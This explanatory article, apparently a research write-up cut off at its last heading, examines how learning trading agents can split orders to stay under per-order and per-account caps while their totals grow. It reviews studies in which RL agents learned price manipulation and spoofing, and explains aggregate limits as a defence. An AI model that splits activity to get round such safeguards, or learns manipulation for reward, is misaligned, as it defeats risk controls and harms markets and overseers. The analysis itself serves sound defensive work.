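# How trading agents can get round mechanical limits by splitting orders, and what aggregation closes the gap

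## What trading limits measure and what they miss

A trading limit is a cap on what a person or program may do in a financial market, such as the number of shares in one order or the size of a holding. A mechanical limit is one that software enforces by comparing a number with a threshold and blocking whatever exceeds it. Each mechanical limit checks one number, but the harm that a firm or exchange fears often depends on the sum of many such numbers across orders, exchanges and accounts. A trading program can therefore keep every number under its cap while the total grows as large as a single forbidden trade.

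The problem is worse with learning agents, trading programs whose behaviour comes from training on reward or data. Nobody wrote out their rules, so nobody can look up in advance how they will divide trades. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, notes that some firms already generate trading signals with advanced AI methods, which can include reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Conventional software then turns the signals into orders, often with no human in between.

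### From the agent to the exchange

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, usually with a worst acceptable price attached. A venue is an exchange or other platform that matches buy and sell orders and keeps the unmatched ones in an order book, ranked by price. The same share often trades on several venues. An account is a broker's or firm's record of one client's or one strategy's trades and holdings, and a single firm may run many accounts. A holding is called a position, which is long if it gains when the price rises and short if it gains when the price falls.

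Traders can also take a position in a share without trading the share itself, by using derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. A future commits two parties to trade at a fixed price on a later date, while an option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to do so.

Price impact is the change in price that a trader's own buying or selling causes. Buying tends to push the price up. Suppose the order book offers 5,000 shares at 20.00, 5,000 at 20.01 and 10,000 at 20.05. An order for 12,000 shares uses up the two cheaper offers and takes its last 2,000 shares at 20.05, and other sellers who notice the demand may raise their prices.

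Suppose an agent decides to buy 2,000 shares. The firm's trading application builds the order and runs the firm's own checks. If the firm reaches the market through a broker, the broker runs its own checks too. The exchange then checks the order before it enters the book, as EU rules require of every trading venue (see *Pre trade controls* from Wiener Börse, the Vienna exchange). The same type of cap can appear at all three points for different reasons. According to *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, FIA, a trader caps order size to stay within its own risk tolerance, and a broker caps it to hold a customer to limits agreed after a risk review. An exchange caps it to keep oversized orders from disturbing the price.

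### The main limits

Maximum order size is the simplest limit. It measures the quantity in a single order when that order is submitted or changed. Traders call it a "fat-finger" limit, and its main targets are typing errors, such as an extra zero, and software faults. A variant measures value, which is price times quantity. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, the chapter on these controls in the EU's technical standard RTS 6, requires trading firms to run both. The parallel provision in *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, from the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, requires venues to run both as well, adapted to each instrument. According to FIA, the cap at the exchange also serves to prevent accidental disruption by orders that exceed the market's liquidity. The limit therefore gives some protection against influence over the price, but it checks each order separately.

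A position limit measures what the trader would hold if all its outstanding orders were filled. Suppose an account is long 300 contracts, has unfilled buy orders for another 150 and faces a cap of 500. A new order to buy 100 would bring the possible position to 550, so the software rejects it even though the account holds only 300. The limit is meant to prevent losses to the firm, or to the broker that guarantees its trades. FIA calls the intraday version a "speed bump" against accidental overtrading, and warns that firms struggle to get an accurate and timely picture of their opening positions when they trade through several channels. Some exchanges have stated the cap in money instead of contracts. ErisX's *Risk Controls* describes a cap on the margin (collateral) required for a futures broker's cumulative portfolio during a trading session, including unfilled orders.

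Message limits count the new orders, changes and cancellations a participant sends each second. They protect the exchange's systems, which one participant's flood of messages can slow for everybody else. A sudden burst may also be a sign that a program has gone wrong. The count doesn't depend on order size, so an order for 10,000 shares counts as one message, the same as an order for one share. A related control, the repeated execution throttle, counts how many times a strategy has executed and shuts it down after a set number until a person turns it back on.

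Other limits add up money over a period. Matrix Executions' *SEC Rule 15c3-5* (2022), one broker's summary of its controls, lists an aggregate daily value alongside caps on single orders. Rule 15c3-5 is the US Market Access Rule. To limit brokers' financial exposure, its text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires them to reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a pre-set credit or capital threshold "in the aggregate". The level of the threshold is a matter of reasonable business judgment, according to SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014). *Market Access Rule*, a page of examination findings from FINRA, which polices US brokers, lists unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks and unreasonable aggregate daily limits among the problems found at firms.

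None of these caps measures price impact. Buying ten million dollars of a heavily traded share barely moves its price, while the same purchase can move a thinly traded share a long way, yet a daily value limit treats the two alike unless somebody sets it separately for each. A price collar rejects an order whose price is too far from a reference price, which catches a mistyped price. But exchanges recalculate the reference as the market moves, so a collar does not measure how far a trader's earlier orders have already moved the price. RTS 6 requires firms to adjust their market and credit risk limits for the changing impact of their orders, and ESMA considers it good practice, "when feasible", for firms to measure that impact during the session and update their controls to match.

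### How the limits reach a learning agent

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly receives a description of its situation, called the state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, gives each available action a probability, and training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. A designer can apply a limit with an action mask, which rules out forbidden actions before the agent chooses, or with a shield, which checks the action after the agent has chosen it.

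*Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (Stappert, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) defines an action mask as a function m(a, s) that equals 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 if it is not. The network produces a raw score for every action. Before converting the scores into probabilities, the software sets the score of each forbidden action to minus infinity, which gives that action a probability of exactly zero and divides all the probability among the allowed actions. If three actions have equal scores, each has a probability of one third, and forbidding one raises the other two to one half. A trading agent might hold 9,000 shares under a position cap of 10,000 and be choosing whether to buy 500, 1,000 or 2,000 more. The mask removes the option to buy 2,000, because that would exceed the cap, and the agent chooses between the other two. Training also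 uses the masked probabilities, so the agent learns to do the best it can with the actions the mask allows.

A shield is a check outside the policy that blocks or replaces an agent's proposed action if it would break a stated rule. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, built a currency-trading simulator with both a mask and a shield. The agent has ten possible actions. One of them, adding to an existing long position, is legal only if the agent has enough free margin and is within a cap on the number of additions. The simulator recomputes the mask of legal actions at every step. If an illegal action still reaches the execution stage, the shield replaces it with "hold", which sends no order, and the software records a violation. The attempt also incurs a small penalty in the agent's reward, with a weight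 of 0.10 against 1.00 for profit.

Neither device adds anything up unless its designer makes it do so. Stappert and colleagues describe how to combine two masks so that an action passes only if both allow it. With one mask per account, the agent must respect every account's cap at once, but no step sums the accounts. The shortcoming lies in the mask's inputs. A mask is a function of the state, so if the state included the running total over all accounts, the same mechanism could forbid any order that would take the total too high. In Saidd's simulator, whether an action is legal depends on a single account's direction, margin and scaling depth. Designers usually write masks by hand. Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train a system to produce masks itself, but it starts from constraints that people have supplied. Either kind of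 mask can therefore limit the total only if someone supplies a constraint on it.

### What separate caps allow in total

Let xᵢ be the quantity that limit number i measures, for instance the shares bought through one account on one venue, and let Lᵢ be its cap. Together the limits require

xᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every i.

The harm depends on a weighted total,

E = Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where the weight wᵢ (zero or more) is the contribution of one unit of xᵢ. For purchases of a single share every weight can be 1. An option contract on that share could count as the number of shares with the same sensitivity to the price. Since no cap refers to any quantity but its own, every xᵢ can sit at its maximum at the same time, and the largest total that the caps allow is

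E_max = Σ wᵢLᵢ.

Suppose a firm trades one stock on three venues through four accounts, and limits each venue-account pair to 10,000 shares a day. There are 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, so the firm can buy 120,000 shares a day without breaching a limit. If the risk manager chose 10,000 because that was the most the market could absorb without disruption, the limits allow twelve times the intended amount. No agent has to plan this. Four agents with one account each, all responding to the same price signal, will reach 120,000 shares if each uses its full allowance on every venue.

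The risk manager could lower the twelve caps to 833 shares each, which would keep the total just under 10,000. But an agent then could not buy 1,000 shares through one account on one venue, even if the other eleven pairs were unused. That would be a serious restriction for a firm whose trading shifts between accounts and venues during the day. The alternative is to add up activity across all the pairs before each order goes out and compare the sum with one cap. For brokers' capital and credit limits, FINRA's *Market Access Controls* mentions both setting granular limits that together make a reasonable threshold and aggregating across accounts and systems before the trade. SEC staff add that a broker with a separate control system for each of several exchanges has to coordinate them.

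The figure of 120,000 assumes that each cap applies to the day's total for its pair. If 10,000 were only a maximum order size, each new order would add to the total and the caps would set no ceiling. A message limit would then set a very loose one. A limit of one order per second on each pair, for example, would allow orders for 7.2 million shares a minute across the twelve pairs.

The weighted sum is an approximation, because real price impact may not grow in proportion to quantity. The argument about the caps doesn't depend on proportionality. If buying more through any one pair never reduces the harm, the worst outcome the caps permit occurs when every pair is at its cap.

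### Ordinary splitting and circumvention

Traders normally split large orders. A pension fund that wants 40,000 shares gives its broker a parent order for all of them, and software cuts it into child orders. These may be equal in size and sent at regular intervals, or sized in proportion to the market's volume. The order book has time to refill between child orders, so the fund pays a lower price than it would for one large purchase. ESMA lists slicing among its everyday examples of algorithmic trading.

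The same briefing also calls for hard blocks, which are limits that traders cannot override, and specifies that a trader should not be able to get past one by slicing the order it stopped. Slicing an order in this way is a case of circumvention, which means reaching an effect that the limits were meant to prevent without breaching any single limit. The trader in ESMA's example does it on purpose, but circumvention doesn't require intent, and a learning agent can arrive at it without any representation of the limit's purpose.

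Suppose the hard block is set at 50,000 shares. The fund's parent order for 40,000 passes and is split into 80 child orders of 500. Another trader enters an order for 60,000, is blocked, and sends 120 orders of 500 instead. An order from one set may match an order from the other in stock, size, price and venue. Each carries identifiers for the account, the trader and the automated strategy. FIA's *Order Handling for Executing Brokers* (2019) explains that exchanges require these identifiers so that they can trace a trade to its source. The identifiers do not show the total that an order belongs to, so a check on single orders cannot distinguish the two. ESMA therefore considers limits on child orders alone insufficient. It expects firms to apply volume or value limits to the parent order too, and to compare the running total of an automated strategy's child orders with the amount set for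 the parent, which also catches a program stuck in a loop.

Whether splitting an order defeats a limit depends on the limit's purpose. A fat-finger cap is meant to catch typing errors, so it hasn't failed when someone deliberately buys 60,000 shares in small pieces. If an exchange set the same cap to stop large orders from moving the price sharply, splitting the order into 120 pieces defeats it if they are sent within a few seconds, but probably not if they are spread over a week.

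ESMA's remedy also assumes that a parent order exists. A learning agent that decides every second whether to buy another 500 shares may never have one. It may have learned this pattern in training merely because small orders passed the limit checks and made money, and the total it buys is not recorded anywhere until someone adds up the trades.

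## How a learning agent comes to split its activity

Trading costs alone can lead a learning agent to spread its purchases, even where nobody has set a limit. Suppose each share bought from an order book raises the price by the same amount. Buying twice as many shares then doubles the average premium per share, so the extra cost of buying x shares in one place is c·x², where c is a constant. A "place" can be a venue, an account that reaches its own set of sellers, or a separate period, provided that buying in one place doesn't raise the price in another.

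### Why splitting pays without any cap

An agent that buys a total of Q shares over n places, with xᵢ shares in place i, pays an extra cost of

C = Σ c·xᵢ².

If it buys the same amount everywhere, each xᵢ is Q/n and the cost is

C = n·c·(Q/n)² = c·Q²/n.

Dividing the shares equally costs the least. One more share in place i costs about 2c·xᵢ, so moving a share from a place with more to a place with fewer saves money until all the amounts are equal.

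If Q = 60,000 shares, n = 12 and c is one millionth of a dollar, buying everything in one place costs an extra $3,600. Splitting the purchase equally over twelve places means buying 5,000 shares in each at an extra cost of $25, or $300 in all, which is one twelfth as much. A cap of 10,000 shares per place would never block any of these orders, although their total is six times the cap. An agent trained only to reduce costs would send the same orders with or without the cap, so a firm could not tell from them whether the cap had any influence.

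Splitting also raises the number of shares worth buying. If the agent expects the price to rise by g per share, its net gain in one place is g·x − c·x², which is largest at x = g/(2c). With g at one cent, an agent with access to one place buys 5,000 shares, and an agent with access to twelve buys 60,000. Twelve agents trained separately, with one place each, would together also buy 60,000.

There is some evidence that trained agents respond to their own price impact in this way. In *(Deep) Learning to Trade*, Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino (2025) put reinforcement learning traders into a simulated market where their orders moved the price, and compared them with a benchmark trader that knew exactly how the market worked. The learning traders adjusted for their own impact and followed the benchmark's general pattern, though in some settings they fell short of it in size.

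The assumption that places don't affect each other is too generous when the same share trades on several venues, because traders quickly carry a price rise from one venue to the rest. Part of the cost then depends on the total:

C = Σ c·xᵢ² + k·Q².

Splitting lowers the first term but not the second. The agent therefore still has a reason to split, but the price rises just as much for the whole market. A limit meant to prevent disorderly prices is intended to contain that market-wide rise.

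### What changes when a cap binds

Now suppose the expected gain is three cents a share. The best purchase in each place rises to 15,000 shares, which exceeds the cap of 10,000. If the agent chooses between buying 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 shares in each place, the net gains are $0, $125, $200 and $225.

A common family of training methods, called policy gradients, changes the score of each action a in proportion to

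π(a)·(r(a) − r̄),

where π(a) is the action's current probability, r(a) its reward and r̄ the average reward under the current policy. Actions that earn more than the average gain in score and the others lose. Suppose that, without a cap, training has already brought the purchase of 15,000 shares to a probability of 85%, with 5% for each of the other actions. The average reward is then $207.50. Buying 10,000 shares earns $200, which is below the average, so its score goes down.

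If a mask removes the largest purchase and the other three actions each have a probability of one third, the average is only $108.33. The purchase of 10,000 shares still earns $200, but this is now $91.67 above the average, so training raises its score until the agent chooses it almost every time. Over twelve places the agent buys 120,000 shares, only a third fewer than the 180,000 it would have bought without the cap.

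The agent never takes the masked action, so it learns nothing about why that action might be harmful, and the reward for the remaining actions includes no term for the total. With a shield instead of a mask, the agent first has to learn from some blocked attempts. If the cap is only a maximum order size, the agent can also buy another 5,000 shares a little later and reach the quantity it would have bought without the cap.

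*Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) roughly illustrates how reward can steer an agent toward actions that remain unrestricted. In its market simulation, a reinforcement learning trader could hold at most 1,000 shares, long or short. The trader also controlled the tone of social media posts written by a language model, and no comparable limit applied to the posts' effect. Another program in the market traded on the sentiment of such posts. The agent was instructed only to maximise reward and was not told what its outputs meant.

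When the agent's posts reached the other program, its mean daily profit across nine securities was about $803, against about $533 when it could not post. Some of the difference may be luck, because each security had only 20 runs and the standard deviation of daily profit was above $1,300 for seven of the nine. Byrd also did not run the agent without the holdings cap, so the experiment shows that the agent used an uncapped action for profit, but not that the cap caused it to do so.

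### When an agent does not learn to split

A fee on each order makes splitting less attractive. With a fee of F per order and one order in each place, the cost of the 60,000 shares becomes c·Q²/n + F·n, and the cheapest number of places is

n = Q·√(c/F).

The optimal number of places is 60 with a fee of $1, 12 with a fee of $25, and three with a fee of $400. Using three places would put 20,000 shares in each, so the cap of 10,000 forces the agent to use at least six, which raises the cost from $2,400 to $3,000. The agent will still buy the full amount if it expects to earn more than $3,000 from the purchase. High fees can therefore stop voluntary splitting without stopping the splitting caused by a cap.

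Noise makes the benefit of splitting hard to learn. Suppose random price moves change the result of each training episode by a standard deviation of $12,000, which is 20 cents a share on 60,000 shares. The difference between one place and twelve is $3,300, which reaches twice its standard error after roughly 100 episodes of each. The difference between eleven places and twelve is only $27, which would take about 1.5 million episodes of each. Doubling the noise quadruples both episode counts. An agent in a noisy market may therefore learn to split roughly and never get near the exact optimum.

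The training horizon also affects whether an agent learns to split its orders. If an episode ends after three orders, an agent with a cap of 10,000 shares per order and one place to trade cannot buy more than 30,000. Designers also set a discount factor, a number below one that reduces the weight of each later reward. At 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value, but at 0.5 it keeps about one millionth, so the agent has practically no reason to build up a position for a gain that comes only at the end.

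An agent can't learn to use venues it has no connection to, and without prices or fills from a venue, it has little basis for choosing how much to send there. But these restrictions don't limit the firm's total if it runs other agents on other venues, because each agent can arrive at 5,000 shares as its own best amount without information about the others.

### An agent that learned to profit from its own price impact

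So far the agent has split its trades to reduce its effect on the price. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) studies an agent that could use small trades to increase that effect. The agent had to complete a round trip, starting and finishing with no holding, so on average it could make money only by moving the price. When such a round trip has a positive expected profit, economists call it dynamic arbitrage, or price manipulation.

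The simulated market has one asset and 21 steps. At each step t the agent trades a quantity vₜ, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, with a cap of 15 units in either direction. The market price follows

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + θ·sign(vₜ)·|vₜ|^δ + σ·ξₜ,

where ξₜ is a random draw from a normal distribution and σ is the volatility. The middle term is permanent impact, which stays in the price. The agent itself pays Sₜ₋₁ + κ·vₜ per unit, and the κ term is a temporary cost that has gone by the next step. The researchers set θ to 0.0001, κ to 0.0003 and δ to 0.1.

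The low value of δ creates the opportunity because it makes permanent impact concave, so impact grows much more slowly than trade size. Buying ten units at once moves the price only 1.26 times as far as buying one, so buying ten units one at a time moves it about eight times as far as buying them together. An agent can push the price up with many small purchases and then sell everything at once at the higher price. In such a market, a cap on order size would steer an agent towards small trades, which move the price most per unit.

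The agent used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm in which one neural network chooses the quantity and another estimates the future reward. It observed its holding, the step number and the price, but had no access to the equations. In early episodes it alternated between buying and selling. After 500 training episodes, it bought through the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last step.

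The researchers compared it with a model-based method that was given the form of the equations and estimated θ, κ and δ from 500 or 5,000 simulated purchases, each carried out at a constant speed. An optimiser then computed the best plan for the estimated values. Two further plans used the true values. One was restricted to a single buying speed and a single selling speed, while the other could vary every trade. The researchers tested each method on 1,000 new simulations and repeated the whole procedure 100 times for the two versions that relied on estimates. The table gives mean final cash in ten-thousandths of a unit of money.

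| Method | σ = 0.0168 | σ = 0.003 | σ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent, 500 episodes | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Model-based, 500 purchases | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Model-based, 5,000 purchases | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| True values, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| True values, free quantities | 48 | 25 | 23 |

At the middle volatility, the agent's profit was small but statistically significant (p = 0.01), and it beat the model-based method even when that method had ten times as much data. With that much data, the model-based method's mean profit was close to zero and was significant in only 5% of the repetitions, about what chance would produce. At the lowest volatility, the agent's profit was again significant (p = 0.001), but the model-based version with 5,000 purchases earned more than twice as much. (The paper's text gives the 500-purchase version as the winner here, but that version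 loses money in the results table.) Estimation error explains the model-based method's heavy losses. At the highest volatility, the estimate of δ from 500 purchases was 0.99, while the true value was 0.1.

The agent probably still made price-moving trades at the highest volatility, although none of the methods made a significant profit there. The standard deviation of its final cash was about 2.6 times σ at all three volatility levels, as one would expect if it had learned trades of much the same size each time. A firm that looked only at profits would have missed these trades, because the extra noise made it impossible to separate profit from luck in 1,000 tests.

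The same figures indicate how little the cap mattered. If the agent's purchases were roughly equal, a spread of this size corresponds to a holding that grew to about one unit before the final sale, compared with a cap of 15. According to the paper's formula for expected cash, buying 0.75 units in each of the first 20 steps and selling 15 at the end would have lost about 0.056, more than a hundred times what the agent earned. The profitable trades were far below the cap, as in the example with 5,000 shares.

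How far this applies to real markets depends on the assumed permanent impact. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite evidence that the immediate impact of single trades is concave, but their arbitrage also requires the permanent impact to be concave. If δ is 1 and the other coefficients stay the same, no round trip in this model makes money on average.

The reward is a more serious weakness. At each step it was

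rₜ = Sₜ·vₜ − κ·vₜ².

A purchase raises the reward here, even though it costs money. The researchers acknowledge that this form favours buying, and when they reversed the sign of the first term, the agent sold first. The choice of direction is harmless because both are equally profitable in the model. But an agent rewarded for every purchase and obliged to sell at the end could well produce the same sequence of buying and then selling even if its trades had no impact on the price. The sequence is therefore weak evidence that the agent had learned about price impact. The small size of its trades is better evidence, because the trades were profitable only at that size and the reward for a single step does not obviously favour small trades. The study also did not test the effect of limits, since the cap was the same in every run.

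### Earlier experiments on learned manipulation

Older studies left less for the agent to discover. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) modelled a trader who moves between levels of portfolio growth by buying and selling two contracts. The trader could choose among four honest actions, four manipulative ones and doing nothing. The manipulative actions represented spoofing, which is placing large orders with the intention of cancelling them, to give a false impression of supply or demand. The model included these actions from the start and specified how spoofing would remove an obstacle to trading, so the agent only had to learn when manipulation was worthwhile.

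In *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, Mizuta (2020) gave the program no strategy. His artificial market contained 900 simple traders who responded to a stock's underlying value, recent price trends and noise. The program had 800 turns, one every ten ticks of the market's clock, and on each it could buy one share, sell one share or do nothing. A genetic algorithm began with 10,000 random lists of actions. Over 1,500 generations, it kept the most profitable lists, recombined them and made random changes.

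Under the winning list, the program bought heavily at the start and pushed the price up. Trend-following traders then carried the price further, and the program sold to them at a profit. Every order was for a single share, so the market in effect had the smallest possible maximum order size and a cap on the program's order rate, but it had no limit on the program's holding. The manipulation came entirely from the total of many single-share orders.

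Mizuta ran the full search only once, and the other traders used the same random numbers in every simulation, so the algorithm may have fitted its trades to one course of events. The comparison with backtesting is more informative. In a backtest, a program trades against recorded prices that its orders cannot change. Trained that way, the program simply bought while the price was below the stock's underlying value. An agent can't learn to exploit its impact on prices from data that its orders don't affect. It also can't learn to save costs by splitting orders unless the designer adds a cost formula to the backtest.

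The same problem limits a more recent study. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) trained an agent whose trades do not affect the price. They call it a manipulator because its reward includes a bonus for turnover, so the study provides little evidence about whether manipulation can arise from profit-seeking.

Other research examines whether agents learn to spoof. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) summarises an earlier simulation in which a reinforcement learning trader whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing, provided it could place and cancel orders. Cartea (2023), in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?*, derived conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to spoof, and found that Nasdaq data were conducive to it. The Nasdaq finding is evidence about incentives in a real market and does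 not show that any real algorithm has spoofed there.

A trader's reward can also come from outside the market where it trades. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a manipulator with outside holdings whose value depended on a benchmark, a reference figure calculated from market trades. Some of its strategies came from deep reinforcement learning. Manipulation reduced the trader's gains in the market but increased its gains from the benchmark by much more. A risk manager who watched only the market account would have seen worsening results and no reason for the trades.

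### Agents tested under several caps

*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, as trading agents in a simulated order book. One set of checks looked at each order separately and, among other things, rejected any order larger than twice the quantity that other traders typically displayed at the best prices. A stricter version applied the same multiple to the total of the new order and the account's unfilled orders on that side of the book. In the paper's example, the single-order check may reject an order for 60 lots (a lot is a standard trading unit) but accept six orders for 10 lots each at the same price, a gap that the cap on the total closes.

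The models seldom ran into the cap on the sum. When Sonnet acted as a market maker, offering to buy and sell at the same time, the stricter checks rejected 89 of its orders, but only 9 for exceeding that cap. Most of the others broke a rule on how many price levels an account could occupy. In a separate task, to buy 40 lots cheaply, the cap reduced the share of the order that Haiku completed by about 5 percentage points. The models received feedback on rejected orders during a session, but nobody trained them on the results, so the experiment doesn't show whether training would lead an agent to split its orders to get round a limit. The experiment also covered only one account, one order book and one instrument.

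Some agents split orders because their instructions call for it. In *LiveMACE* (2026), an evaluation of language-model traders, a risk engine caps the value of a single order. The agent is also instructed to spread any position change above 10% of its total equity over several intervals, to reduce market impact. An agent that follows both rules will make such a change through a series of orders that are each within the cap.

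The limits in these systems also vary in what they add up and in whether they work at all. The trading system in *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), built for markets in which people bet on future events, checks each order against caps on the single trade, on total exposure and across related contracts on the same event. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), an audit of options-trading agents, found a system whose code contained the advertised caps on value and quantity, but the functions that validated option orders never called them. An experiment on caps would first have to confirm that they act on every order.

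No known experiment trains an agent under several separate caps and measures the total quantity it reaches. Such an experiment would need a simulated market with several places to trade, whose prices partly move together, and a reward equal to the agent's profit after costs. Researchers would train the agent from scratch under each of three conditions: no caps, a cap in each place, and those caps plus one on the total. They would record the total quantity and the price change in each case, over enough repeated runs to separate the differences from noise.

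The version without caps is essential because it shows how much the agent splits its orders merely to save costs. If the simple cost model is right and the shared impact is small, caps of 10,000 shares in each of twelve places should change nothing when the expected gain is one cent a share. At three cents, they should reduce the total from about 180,000 shares to 120,000. A total that stayed near 10,000 would count heavily against the argument. The researchers could then vary the noise, the fees, the length of an episode and what the agent can observe. They should also repeat the test with twelve agents, each confined to one place. The model predicts the same totals in that case, even though no agent can see the others' trades.

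## Many small orders in place of one large one

A maximum order size applies to one order at a time, while the price responds to everything a trader buys over minutes or hours. Studies of large trades have found that the total quantity predicts the average price move well, even when the number of orders is left out.

### The square-root law

Researchers summarise this finding in the square-root law of price impact:

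I = Y·σ·√(Q/V).

Here, I is the average price change from the start of a parent order to its end, as a percentage of the price and in the direction of the trade. Q is the number of shares in the parent order, V is the number the market trades in a day, and σ is the stock's daily volatility, the typical size of its daily price moves. Y is a constant, usually close to 1, that researchers estimate from past trades. The formula does not include the size or number of the child orders.

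Suppose a trader buys 60,000 shares of a stock that trades 6 million a day, so that Q/V is 1%. With Y = 1 and σ = 2%, the impact is

I = 1 × 2% × √0.01 = 0.2%,

or ten cents on a $50 share. Under a cap of 10,000 shares per order, the trader needs at least six orders. Under a cap of 500, the trader needs 120. The formula gives 0.2% in both cases.

Applying the formula to each child order and adding up the results overstates the impact. An order for 500 shares has an impact of 0.018% by itself, and 120 times that is 2.2%, eleven times too much. Because of the square root, the price rises quickly at first and then more slowly. The first 500 shares add 0.018%, the last 500 add less than 0.001%, and the first quarter of the purchase produces half of the total impact. The simulated market of Tsaknaki and colleagues, by contrast, applied a concave formula to every trade separately.

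A designer of limits can also use the formula in reverse. To keep the average impact at or below a chosen level I*, the total has to satisfy

Q ≤ V·(I*/(Y·σ))².

For an impact of 0.2%, this gives the 60,000 shares in the example. If volatility doubles to 4%, the largest acceptable total falls to 15,000. A fixed share limit that suits a calm day is therefore four times too high on a day with twice the volatility.

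### How well the law fits

The most complete test so far is *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which used records covering every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from January 2012 to November 2019. Earlier studies mostly relied on private data from particular hedge funds. The paper examined market orders, which trade immediately at the best available price. It treated a trader's consecutive market orders in the same direction as one parent order and measured how far the price moved over the whole run.

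They then fitted a curve of the form I = c·Q^δ, with Q scaled by daily volume and I by daily volatility. The square-root law requires δ to be 0.5. Across 2,299 estimates, the average was 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.071. They counted each stock separately before and after the exchange changed its system in 2015. To test whether the scatter reflected real differences between stocks, they simulated prices that obeyed the law exactly. The simulated data also gave an average of 0.489, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Limited data can therefore explain the gap from 0.5 and nearly all of the scatter.

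The result also held for individual traders, with an average exponent of 0.493 among 1,293 active ones. These estimates varied more than those for stocks, but by about as much as the simulation predicted. The constant Y averaged 0.842 across stocks and 1.501 across traders, which would put the impact in the example at 0.17% or 0.30%. A value of 1 is good enough for a rough calculation, but a firm that sets limits should estimate its own Y.

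These are averages over a very large number of trades. In the example, random price moves during a day-long purchase are about 2%, ten times the expected impact. A firm would need about 400 such purchases to measure an impact of that size at twice its standard error. It can't observe its impact during a single purchase, so it has to estimate it from the total. The measured impact also includes some price rises that would have happened anyway, because traders buy when they expect the price to rise.

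*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) reports the same exponent for Apple shares, using parent orders reconstructed from trades in a public data feed that does not identify traders. It attributes the impact to the direction and sequence of the orders. If that is right, a run of purchases by several traders may move the price in the same way as a run by one, which would matter to a firm whose agents all buy the same stock. But the evidence is a single study of one very heavily traded stock.

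### Where speed and pattern still matter

The formula also leaves out how long the trader takes, so it predicts the same impact whether the trader buys 60,000 shares in ten minutes or over a whole day. That can't be true at every speed, and several studies describe where the prediction fails.

According to *Trading with market resistance and concave price impact* (2026), the square-root pattern holds mainly for large volumes, and when an order's total size is small, its impact is roughly proportional to that size. *Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives a similar change for the trading rate, the trader's share of market activity while the order is running. In that theory, impact is proportional to the trading rate when the rate is low and to its square root when the rate is high. Impact also grows with the square root of the order's duration.

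Suppose a trader trades at half the rate for twice as long, so the total traded stays the same. At high rates the two changes cancel, and the impact stays the same. At low rates the impact falls by about 29%, because halving the rate cuts it by half while doubling the duration raises it by only 41%.

The same paper expresses the law in terms of the number of executions, calculated as the total quantity divided by the typical trade size. If the number of trades mattered more than the number of shares, cutting the same purchase into twice as many pieces would raise its impact by 41%. When most trades are close to the typical size, the number of trades and the number of shares rise together, so their effects are hard to tell apart. But on either reading, splitting the order more finely doesn't reduce its impact.

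The price usually falls back somewhat after a purchase ends, and researchers disagree about how far. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) compares theories in which the impact is permanent with others in which it decays. The answer affects how long a firm should keep counting an old purchase towards a trader's total.

### Does splitting give the market time to adjust?

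Splitting a large order does not remove all of its price impact, although many brokers would call it the remedy. The order book can refill between child orders, which is a good reason to prefer 120 small orders to a single order for 60,000 shares. But the square-root law describes trades that their owners had mostly split already, so the 0.2% is the average impact that remains after other traders have had a chance to respond.

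How much other traders respond to a split order seems to depend on what they know about it. *Trading in the Sunshine or in the Shade* (Barone and Lillo, 2026) studies Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange whose records are public. Its traders can use a built-in service that cuts a parent order into slices and sends one every 30 seconds. The service publishes the order's direction, total size and duration at the start. Some traders instead split their orders privately. Barone and Lillo reconstructed those parent orders by grouping trades from the same address in the same direction, with less than 30 minutes between consecutive trades.

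In a comparison of about 465,000 announced orders with 4.3 million hidden ones from July 2025 to March 2026, the announced orders moved the price about 9 basis points (hundredths of a percent) less by the time they finished, at median volatility and after adjusting for differences in execution. Some time after completion, the remaining price change was about 5 basis points smaller than for hidden orders. While an announced order was running, other traders displayed more quantity in the order book, and the increase was larger for larger orders.

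Traders chose whether to announce their orders, so the comparison is not an experiment. Those with no special information about the price have less to lose by announcing, and their trades would have had less lasting impact anyway. The median announced order also made up only 0.45% of market volume during its execution, compared with 3.4% for the median hidden order, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of that difference.

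Even so, the increase in displayed quantity supports the idea that other traders supply more liquidity when they know the total. A learning agent that sends a stream of unannounced orders doesn't give them that information, so its orders belong with the hidden ones. Hidden orders did worse when they ran alongside announced orders in the same direction. For every ten-percentage-point rise in the announced orders' dominance on that side, the price change that remained after the hidden orders was 0.8 to 0.9 basis points larger.

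### Citigroup: size checks without a total

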